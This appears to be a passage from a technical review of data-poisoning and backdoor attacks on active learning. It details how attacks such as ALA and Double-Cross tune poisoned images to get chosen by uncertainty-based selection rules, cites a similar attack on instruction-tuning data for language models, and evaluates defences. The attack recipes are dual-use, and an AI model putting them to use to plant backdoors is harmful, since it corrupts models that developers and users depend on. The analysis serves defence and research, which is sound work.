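Getting close to the maximum entropy is enough if the victim uses a threshold. For a given margin m, entropy is highest when the nine less likely classes each have probability (1 − m)/10. With a margin of 0.3, each of the nine has probability 0.07, the leading class has 0.37, and the entropy is 2.04. Any input with higher entropy must have a margin below 0.3. A sample at about 89% of the maximum entropy would therefore meet the margin threshold used in the Double-Cross simulations, even if the attacker didn't know that the system used margins.

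Pool-based selection is harder for the attacker. Suppose the model gives the leading class a probability of 0.28 on the attacker's sample and the other nine classes 0.08 each. The entropy is 2.17, or 94% of the maximum, but the margin is 0.20. An ordinary image on which two classes tie at 0.49 has an entropy of 0.82 and a margin of zero. If the pool contains enough images like that, a margin rule will fill its batch with them and leave out the attacker's sample.

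### An attack tuned to entropy

ALA, the attack by Zhi and colleagues, tests this kind of mistake. It tunes every poisoned image for entropy, whichever of the three uncertainty rules the victim uses. For each target class, it works as follows:

1. The attacker ranks the unlabelled pool by entropy and labels the top images by hand until they have enough from the target class.
2. They make 100 altered copies of each one by adding noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or contrast.
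3. They add the trigger to every copy and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. They keep the copy with the highest entropy, remove the trigger and use the image as the starting point for another round of changes.

The search runs for up to 15 rounds. It tunes the image under the trigger and keeps the trigger fixed, whereas Double-Cross tunes the trigger.

Although Zhi and colleagues give their attacker the model's parameters, these four steps use only its outputs. The patch trigger needs gradients, but the wave trigger doesn't, because it is a fixed pattern. An outsider who received full confidence vectors could therefore run the wave version by querying the victim about 1,500 times per image. That makes ALA a fair test of what an attacker can do with confidence vectors but without knowing the exact rule.

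Double-Cross used the selection rule to poison a model four years before ALA, with a learned trigger and a margin rule. Zhi and colleagues do not cite it and describe ALA as the first framework to take this approach. ALA adds a comparison of several rules under the same attack.

The attack targeted three image classifiers, one each for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). The table shows the share of poisoned images that each rule had selected after ten rounds of labelling. Every poisoned image carried the wave trigger and had gone through 15 rounds of tuning.

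| Dataset | Share of pool poisoned | Random | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 8.6% | 89.4% | 95.8% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.4% | 73.6% | 82.0% | 27.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5% | 9.4% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 11.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1% | 10.1% | 79.7% | 76.0% | 11.5% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 11.6% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 31.0% |
| SVHN | 1% | 11.0% | 86.2% | 88.6% | 23.6% |

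Poison designed for the entropy rule worked just as well when the learner used least confidence instead. On CIFAR-10, the least-confidence rule selected even more of the poison than the entropy rule did. The attack was much weaker when the learner used the margin rule, which on Fashion-MNIST selected barely more poison than random choice.

The formulas suggest why. With ten classes, an entropy above 2.04 forces the leading probability below 0.37, so a sample tuned for entropy will also do well on least confidence. The same entropy allows any margin from zero to 0.3, and nothing in the search favors small margins. The pool may have made this worse, because it held only distorted images that the model misclassified, many of them probably near a tie between two classes. Zhi and colleagues don't report the poisoned images' margins, so this explanation is untested.

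Tuning for the wrong score still helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poison, the margin rule selected 14.6% of the triggered images before tuning and 35.5% after it. Under the entropy rule, the rate rose from 29.1% to 89.4%, reaching 75.9% after five rounds of tuning.

The published selection rates for SVHN, the house-number dataset, with 0.5% poison are identical for the wave and patch triggers, even in the random baseline, so one table is probably a copy of the other. The patch results with 1% poison look very different, which suggests that the duplicated figures belong to the wave trigger. If so, the 85.4% selection rate for untuned house numbers is not comparable with the 2% for clothing, which came from the patch trigger. The wave trigger's rate on clothing was 20.6%.

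### From selection to a working backdoor

The next table gives the attack success rates for the same tests. The last column shows the rates when the researchers forced all the poison into the first round.

| Dataset | Share of pool poisoned | Random | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin | All poison forced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 16.4% | 43.7% | 48.2% | 30.0% | 46.0% |
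| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 19.9% | 48.1% | 52.2% | 38.1% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 33.6% | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1% | 21.6% | 34.2% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| SVHN | 0.5% | 64.6% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 77.3% | 91.6% |
| SVHN | 1% | 84.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 90.6% | 94.3% |

Assuming the wrong rule weakened the backdoor less than it reduced selection. Under the margin rule, the attacker kept between a third and two-thirds of the backdoor improvement over random selection that they got under the entropy rule, but at most a third of the improvement in selection.

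Timing probably explains part of this. On Fashion-MNIST with 0.5% poison, the margin rule selected 7.2% of the poisoned images in the first round, whereas random choice would pick about 1%. The margin rule selected few in the next nine rounds, and random choice slowly reached a similar total. But the margin rule's poison had been in the training set for longer.

Nearly all the extra selection happened in the first round. Zhi and colleagues suggest that retraining moves the decision boundaries, so the new model is less uncertain about images tuned to the old one. An attacker who can submit images only once therefore needs as many of them as possible to be selected in the first batch.

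The SVHN results show that a wrong guess matters little if the model learns the trigger easily. With 1% poison, the margin rule selected less than a quarter of the poisoned images, but the backdoor succeeded 90.6% of the time. Random selection did almost as well. The paper's headline success rate of 94% comes from this dataset. The introduction pairs it with a 43% improvement over random selection, but in the settings that reached 94%, the gap was only 10 to 20 percentage points.

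That gap is also uncertain. Tuning should make no difference to random selection, yet on SVHN with 0.5% poison the random baseline ranged from 51.1% to 74.0% across the four levels of tuning, so small differences between rules on this dataset may be noise.

Assuming the wrong rule reduced the attack's success more when the trigger was harder to learn. With the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% poison, the attack success rate was 25.0% under the entropy rule and 26.5% under least confidence, but only 13.7% under the margin rule. Random selection gave 10.8%.

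### Tuning for margin when the victim uses something else

Double-Cross would have the opposite mismatch if the victim ranked by entropy or least confidence, because its gray-box generator minimises the margin. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues acknowledged that aiming for the wrong criterion might affect this version of the attack, but left this to future work.

ALA's results can't settle this, because a sample with a low margin need not have high entropy. Suppose the generator alters a picture of a Rottweiler so that the model's prediction is split evenly between "Rottweiler" and "Dobermann". The margin is then zero, but a genuine photograph that splits the prediction evenly among ten breeds would rank far higher under either of the other rules. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, so a large pool may well contain such photographs.

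The poisoned image could still pass a lenient threshold in a stream. The generator might also spread the probability over many classes, although its loss does not reward this. Researchers could check without training a new generator by counting how many of the existing Double-Cross images an entropy rule selects.

An attacker who expects to face different rules could add an entropy term to the loss:

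L = Σ m(tᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [a × margin(xᵢ + tᵢ) − b × entropy(xᵢ + tᵢ)]

Here m is again the visibility penalty, and a and b set the weight of each goal. Raising the entropy means spreading probability from the leading classes across the rest, which may need a stronger pattern than creating a tie between two similar breeds. If so, the attacker would have to accept a more visible trigger in exchange for protection against guessing the wrong selection rule.

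### The right score on the wrong model

Assuming the wrong model can weaken an attack more than assuming the wrong rule. Zhi and colleagues tuned images on one model and tested them on others with a different architecture or different random starting parameters. Both selection and attack success fell to about the level of random selection. Common methods for making attacks work on several models, such as tuning against a group of them, did not help.

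They found that the images with high entropy differ from model to model, even when the models perform similarly. Two classifiers can both classify 95% of a set of photographs correctly and still give uncertain predictions on different ones. An attacker who knows that the victim ranks by entropy, but has to calculate it on a substitute model, may therefore get values that differ from the victim's.

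This result suggests that a substitute's confidence vectors may not be equivalent to the victim's. It comes from one attack, and Zhi and colleagues describe it without giving selection rates. An attacker who can query the victim, like the one in Double-Cross, avoids the problem.

### Poison made without regard to selection

An attacker might also ignore selection, add a trigger to random images and hope that the rule picks some of them. Mendez's master's thesis from Delft University of Technology gives limited evidence of how well this works. The thesis has passed a degree examination, which is a lighter check than peer review.

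The victim was a small image classifier that selected samples by least confidence. For this comparison, Mendez used two kinds of trigger, one made of faint noise and one that slightly warps the image. The attacker added the trigger either to random images in the pool before selection or to random images the rule had already selected. The datasets were handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

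Poisoning after selection succeeded more often than poisoning before it in all twelve comparisons, but the gap varied widely. With the warping trigger and a 1% poisoning rate, poisoning before selection succeeded 98.6% of the time on digits, compared with almost 100% for poisoning after selection. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 51.0%, which was the lowest for poison that ignored the selection rule, and 89.3%.

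An outsider should not expect to do as well. In the thesis, the learner requested 1,500 labels in each of 15 rounds, or 22,500 in total. The pools held 47,400 images each for digits and CIFAR-10 and 31,024 for traffic signs, so by the end the learner had labels for nearly half of the first two pools and almost three-quarters of the third. A poisoned image therefore had a good chance of being selected under almost any rule. In the tests by Zhi and colleagues, the learner obtained labels for only a tenth of the pool. The poisoned images in the thesis also appear to have carried false labels, which an outsider can't arrange if the annotators are accurate.

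The lower success rates could mean that the rule selected poisoned images less often than clean ones. Counting the poisoned images that reached training would test this. The poisoning rate was a percentage of the whole pool in one case and of the selected images in the other, but if the rule selected poisoned and clean images equally often, a 1% rate would put about 225 poisoned images into training in both cases. A lower count would mean that the rule selected poisoned images less often.

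The thesis reports success rates for this experiment but not how many poisoned images the rule selected. On traffic signs, poisoning before selection lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 32 percentage points, compared with 9 to 14 points for poisoning after selection. Mendez calls the loss of accuracy low, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. If the rule had not selected the poisoned images, accuracy should have stayed closer to normal. The rule may instead have selected many of them without the model reliably learning the trigger.

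A separate experiment in the thesis tested which of the selected images make the best poison. The attacker added visible squares or a small checkerboard to the images the model was most confident about, the ones it was least confident about, or a random set. Poisoning the most confident images worked best. With a deeper network on CIFAR-10, the success rate was about 90% for those images and below about 10% for the least confident ones.

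This result may be due to the false labels, rather than to samples that attract an uncertainty rule being poor poison. The training push towards a label is 1 minus its current probability, so labelling a picture "frog" when the model is 95% sure that it shows a ship gives a push of at least 0.95. With the true label, the push towards "ship" would be only 0.05. Images that the model classifies confidently can therefore work well as poison in a dirty-label attack but poorly in a clean-label attack, which is the kind an outsider has to use.

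### Rules that do not rank by uncertainty

The victims in all of these experiments ranked samples by uncertainty, so the attackers were wrong at most about which uncertainty formula the victim used. Zhi and colleagues left diversity-based and hybrid rules to future work, and suggested that attacks on them might have to use distances between features, or the way samples cluster, to choose and tune the poison. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stated that Double-Cross remains possible against more elaborate rules based on clustering, but they tested it only against margin sampling.

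An attacker who tunes a sample for uncertainty does not control where it lies relative to the others. ALA's poisoned images all come from one class and carry the same trigger, so their features may be similar. A diversity rule might select the first few and then treat the rest as repeats. Feature collisions would have a worse version of this problem under the same rule.

With a hybrid rule, the outcome can depend on a weight that the attacker doesn't know. Suppose the victim puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates

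w × uncertainty + (1 − w) × diversity

A poisoned image has an uncertainty score of 0.95 and a diversity score of 0.40. A genuine image has scores of 0.70 and 0.80. If w, the weight on uncertainty, is 0.5, the genuine image ranks higher, with a total of 0.75 to the poisoned image's 0.675. If w is 0.7, the poisoned image ranks higher, with 0.785 to 0.73. The order changes at a weight of about 0.62.

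At w = 0.5, further tuning for uncertainty could not get the poisoned image selected. Even with a perfect uncertainty score of 1, its total would be 0.70. The attacker would also have to raise the image's diversity score, which would require knowing something about the images the victim has already labelled.

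## Whether hiding or randomising the rule protects the learner

A developer can try to defend the learner by keeping the selection rule's weight secret or changing it at random between rounds. In the hybrid example, the rule rejected the poisoned image at a weight of 0.5 and selected it at 0.7, so an attacker who did not know the weight could not tell whether the rule would select the image.

### Keeping the rule secret

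Keeping the selection rule secret takes almost no effort and can make an attack less efficient. ALA's poison was tuned for entropy, and its selection rate on CIFAR-10 fell by more than half when the victim ranked by margin. To avoid this, an attacker has to tune for several scores at once, which takes more effort and perhaps a more visible trigger. Secrecy is also realistic in some settings. According to *Adversarial Learning*, assuming that an attacker knows the whole classifier is reasonable only if the classifier is public or the attacker is an insider, because the operator of a security system has no incentive to publish its details.

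The usual objection to hiding the rule is that secrets can leak, so a defence should work even against an attacker who knows it. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, which shares two authors with the 2017 review, accepts that "security by obscurity" is unreliable and that an attacker could plausibly know everything about a classifier. It considers such knowledge less plausible for a separate detector that screens inputs for attacks. Outsiders do not see a selection rule at work either, but it should be easier to guess than a detector. Detectors can be built in countless ways, whereas only a few uncertainty formulas are in wide use, and many customers of a service like SageMaker probably keep its default.

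A guess is therefore often good enough. Suppose the victim is equally likely to use entropy, least confidence or margin, and the attacker tunes for entropy. In ALA's CIFAR-10 tests with the wave trigger and 0.5% poison, these rules selected 89.4%, 95.8% and 35.5% of the poison respectively, an average of 73.6%. That is about 16 percentage points lower than if the victim were known to use entropy.

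The published attacks also need less knowledge of the rule than the case for secrecy assumes. The black-box version of Double-Cross and Müller and Böttinger's feature collision both work without the rule's formula, and ALA's threat model does not list knowledge of it. All three rely on the victim preferring uncertain samples, so a developer who secretly selected for diversity instead might frustrate them. Most of that protection would come from the diversity rule itself, because secrecy would only delay the attacker in discovering the rule and spreading out the poisoned samples.

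Hiding the model's outputs may protect the learner better than hiding the rule. Poison that Zhi and colleagues tuned on a substitute model did no better than it did under random selection, even though the victim still preferred uncertain samples. However, the black-box Double-Cross attacker needed only predicted labels, and a public service has to return at least those.

*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a similar attack on the data used to teach language models to follow instructions. For each instruction, the attacker writes several versions of a harmful record, scores them with the victim's selector or a faithful copy, and submits the version with the highest score. Knowing only the selector's name would not let the attacker calculate these scores, unless the selector is a public model that anyone can download.

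### Unknown and unpredictable rules

If a secret selection rule never changes, an attacker who discovers it can predict every later selection. A rule that draws fresh random numbers each round remains unpredictable even to someone who has read its code.

For an attacker with only one attempt, the difference between hiding and randomising the rule may not matter. If the developer makes a single random choice between entropy, least confidence and margin, with equal odds, the attacker's expected selection rate is 73.6%, the same as when the formula is fixed but secret. The difference matters when the attacker can try again. They could submit one batch tuned for entropy and another tuned for margin, each with its own trigger, and see which trigger works on the retrained model. This would help them plan the next batch if the rule were fixed, but not if the developer chose at random again.

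Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining several selection rules so that an attacker cannot tune the attack to a fixed one. They did not test this, and their results show that mixing rules helps only if the rules select different poisoned samples. Entropy and least confidence select nearly the same ones, so switching between them would achieve little. Adding random selection as a fourth equally likely option would lower the expected rate from 73.6% to 57.3%.

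A developer can also randomise the ranking itself. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) describes a method that adds random noise to every sample's score or rank and then takes the top samples as usual. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, proposed three versions of this method to improve accuracy. They reasoned that each new label changes the scores of the remaining samples, so a single ranking is a poor way to choose a whole batch. Their versions did better than taking the top scores and needed almost no extra computing. A developer may therefore be able to make selection less predictable without losing accuracy.

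How much poison this keeps out depends on the kind of noise. Suppose a pool of 10,000 samples includes 100 poisoned ones with the highest scores, and the developer takes a single batch of 1,000. Without noise, all 100 get in. If the chance of drawing a sample is proportional to its score, and the poisoned samples score twice as high as the clean ones, about 19 get in. If the chance is proportional to 1 divided by the sample's rank, about 98 get in, because this rule strongly favours the top ranks.

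### The 2017 test of mixed selection

*Adversarial Learning* tested a mixed rule against the attack that moves samples onto the decision boundary. In each round, with probability p, the learner picks the sample with the highest expected utility; otherwise, it picks the one the model is least certain about. Random selection could also replace expected utility in the mixture. Uncertainty sampling was kept as part of the rule because it is good at finding classes that nobody has labelled yet, although the paper acknowledges that it helps the attacker.

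Expected utility is the usefulness score from the attack, and computing it requires retraining the model once for each label a sample might get. The attacker submits the boundary sample with the lowest score, while the expected-utility part of the mixed rule selects the sample with the highest.

Both experiments began with 105 samples from each of two classes. The learner started with labels for five from each class, and the reviewers used another five from each to convert the classifier's output into probabilities. This left a pool of 190, to which the attacker added one sample per round. The test sets had 400 samples for the artificial two-feature problem and 918 for the handwritten fives and sixes. The annotator again labelled samples according to the best boundary, and the reviewers averaged ten runs of each experiment.

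| Rule | Artificial data, under attack | Digits, under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only (p = 0) | Less accurate for about 15 labels, then recovers | Least accurate | Most accurate on digits |
| Mixed (p from 0.25 to 0.75) | More accurate as p rises | More accurate as p rises | Little difference between values of p |
| Expected utility only (p = 1) | Fastest improvement at first, but a worse final boundary | Fastest improvement at first, but a worse final boundary | A worse final boundary |
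| Random | Resists the attack, but ends less accurate than the mixtures | Does well | Does poorly on digits |

The reviewers plotted the error rates as curves and reported in words that mixing caused no significant loss of accuracy or increase in the number of labels needed. Mixing must have reduced performance somewhat on digits, since pure uncertainty sampling did best there without an attack, but the reduction was evidently small.

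Randomness was only part of the defence, since the attack barely affected expected utility alone, which involves no random choice. But expected utility picked too many samples from one class, and mixing in some uncertainty sampling reduced this bias. At p = 0.75, the learner would use uncertainty for about four of its first 15 labels, so it would select about four of the attacker's samples instead of 15.

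The attacker aimed every sample at uncertainty sampling, even when the learner used the mixture. An attacker who knew about the mixture might look for samples that had high expected utility but still did harm. That would be difficult for a saboteur, whose samples are supposed to teach the model as little as possible. It may be easier for an attacker planting a backdoor, because a picture of a Rottweiler can be useful to the model and also carry a faint trigger, but the reviewers did not test backdoors.

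Expected utility also takes a lot of computation. With 190 candidates and two possible labels, the learner has to train 380 trial models before each request. This is manageable for a small linear classifier but not for a large neural network, whose developer would need to pair uncertainty sampling with a rule that takes less computation, such as random selection, which takes the least.

### How much poison a mixture lets in

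If a pool of 10,000 samples contains 100 poisoned ones and the learner picks 1,000 at random, it will select about 10 of them:

1,000 × 100 / 10,000 = 10

If the learner selects samples at random, the number of poisoned samples that reach training will usually fall between 4 and 16. Tuning the samples cannot change this, so the attacker can only submit more. To get about 50 into training, they would have to poison 500 of the 10,000 samples, which takes more work and makes the attack easier for the developer to notice.

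Selecting only half the samples at random can be far less effective than selecting them all at random. Suppose the developer labels batches of 100 and chooses half of each batch by score. If an attacker's 10 poisoned samples have the highest scores in the pool, all 10 will be among the 50 chosen by score, just as they would be if the whole batch were chosen that way. In general, if the developer labels B samples per batch and chooses a share q of them by score, choosing the rest at random limits top-scoring poison only when there are more than q × B such samples.

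With batches of 10, the scoring rule picks only five of the attacker's samples, and the random half is unlikely to pick any of the other five. The developer then retrains the model, which may become less uncertain about the remaining poison, as seems to have happened in the tests by Zhi and colleagues. If the scores stay high, however, the mixture only delays the other five samples until the next batch.

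Mixing in random selection helps most when the learner picks few samples per round. The 2017 experiments used one sample per round, the most favourable case. In ALA's CIFAR-10 tests, each batch had about 100 places and the pool contained about 50 poisoned images. The entropy rule selected about 45 of them in the first round. If half the batch had been chosen at random, the entropy rule would still have had 50 places to fill, enough for all 45 if they ranked above the clean images.

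### Random selection and its cost

A developer who picks every sample at random makes tuning pointless but gives up the benefit of active learning. ALA's results suggest that this benefit is sometimes small. The table shows accuracy on clean images after ten rounds, with the wave trigger, 0.5% poison and 15 rounds of tuning.

| Dataset | Random | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
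| CIFAR-10 | 57.8% | 55.2% | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50.1% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| SVHN | 62.1% | 62.1% | 62.1% | 63.5% |

Random selection was never more than three percentage points behind the best rule, and on CIFAR-10 it beat all three uncertainty rules. This may be because the model had misclassified every image in the pool, so almost any label would have taught it something. In an ordinary pool, where the model already classifies most samples correctly, random selection would waste more labels.

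Random selection doesn't guarantee safety either. On SVHN, the model learned the wave trigger so easily that the backdoor usually worked even when the learner chose examples at random.

Randomising the selection also does nothing about false labels. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, trained a classifier to tell aeroplanes from frogs while an attacker mislabelled data. With random selection, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Their method, which combines active learning with adversarial retraining, reached 89% using a third of the dataset on average. The retraining adds artificial labelled examples to the training set without using more of the labelling budget.

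### Training the model to ignore small changes

Some defences leave selection alone and try to stop the model from learning the trigger. Robust training makes the model classify each image correctly even after the worst small change to it. It looks for parameters θ that minimise

Σ max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the training loss, y is the label of image x, and ε is the size of the largest change δ that the training allows for. If the trigger is one of these small changes, the model should learn to ignore it and rely on the dog.

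Double-Cross tested robust training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, applying it in every retraining round. The attack succeeded on 15.5% of triggered images with the trigger pattern scaled by 0.75 and on 23.2% at full strength. Against ordinary training, the black-box attack had averaged 67.67% on the same dataset. The full-strength test ran for only 20 rounds, compared with 50 for the fainter pattern, and the researchers thought more rounds might add 1 to 10 points.

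They concluded that robust training hinders the attack but doesn't prevent it, and that the remaining success rate could still do significant damage. Whether the damage is significant depends on the attacker's purpose. If the test images included the target class, around a tenth of them would have received its label without any backdoor, so a success rate of 15.5% may reflect only a slight effect. A success rate of 23.2% would be useful to a spammer who can send many versions of the same advertisement.

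This test was demanding in one respect, because the attacker could adapt to the defence. The researchers tried a range of limits on the pattern's strength against the robust model, whereas the attacker in the 2017 study never adapted.

The defence also makes the model less accurate on normal images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95% without robust training, 90% at ε = 0.5 and 81% at ε = 1. A larger ε would cover stronger triggers but reduce accuracy further. The published robust model for ImageNet lost at least 20% in accuracy at every setting, so the researchers used CIFAR-10 instead.

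Fajri, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Active Learning (RoAL)*, combine uncertainty sampling with a method that protects what the model has already learned. During retraining, they add a penalty

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the earlier value of a parameter, θᵢ its new value, Fᵢ a measure of its importance for earlier data, and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes it costly to change important parameters, so an attack is less likely to make the model forget.

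Fajri and colleagues describe an attacker who alters unlabelled data to influence selection. In their experiments, however, the learner first selects its samples by entropy, and the researchers then alter part of the labelled data using a fixed sequence of five standard attacks. The results show how well the model copes with inputs altered after selection, but not whether the method would stop poison built to get selected. A backdoor might also be able to use parameters that the penalty leaves free to change.

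### Filtering out unusual samples

An anomaly filter removes samples that look unlike the rest of the data. *Adversarial Learning* argues that a fairly simple filter would probably have stopped the 2014 attack, which needed annotators to label many artificial samples near the boundary. The Double-Cross researchers were more doubtful, because active learning is supposed to find unusual samples. A new kind of advertisement may be as unusual as a poisoned one, and removing it defeats the purpose of updating the model.

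Suppose the selection rule picks 1,000 samples, of which 50 are poisoned. A filter catches 80% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. It removes 40 poisoned samples and 95 clean ones, so about 70% of what it removes is clean, and 10 poisoned samples still reach training. The clean samples it removes are likely to include some of the most novel in the batch.

Filters based on training loss face the same problem. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes co-teaching, in which two networks pick training samples for each other and prefer those with a small loss, assuming their labels are probably clean. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.48, the loss is about 0.73. An uncertainty rule sends annotators samples like the second, and co-teaching would tend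 to leave them out. Co-teaching would also have no wrong label to find in a clean-label attack.

The developer could send suspicious samples to a second annotator instead of discarding them, to avoid losing the novel ones. But this annotator would have to recognise a trigger. The Double-Cross patterns become visible when a person zooms in, but the researchers thought they would be hard to describe in instructions because the attacker can always change the pattern.

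The 2025 survey recommends a layered defence that compares each sample's features with those of its neighbours or of a typical member of its class, trains the model robustly, and cleans up any samples these checks flag. It also recommends testing the whole system against modern clean-label attacks designed with the defence in mind.

### When the attacker knows the defence

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* calls an attack reactive if it exploits knowledge of a defence, and reports that such attacks have defeated many defences. Any defence that scores samples is open to such attacks. For example, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) proposes training on a small subset that covers the information in the clean data but contains almost no poison. The method must choose that subset by some criterion, and an attacker who knew the criterion could try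 to tune poison to meet it, much as ALA tunes images for entropy.

A developer can check for this weakness by making poisoned samples, tuning them with full knowledge of the selection rule and any filters, and adding them to a copy of the pool. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* offers a suitable measure, E, which is above 1 when selection concentrates the poison and below 1 when selection dilutes it. If E is the poisoned share after selection divided by the share before, the ALA tests on CIFAR-10 give about 8.9 for entropy, 3.6 for margin and 0.9 for random selection. The developer can calculate E from the list of selected samples, before paying for labels or retraining the model.
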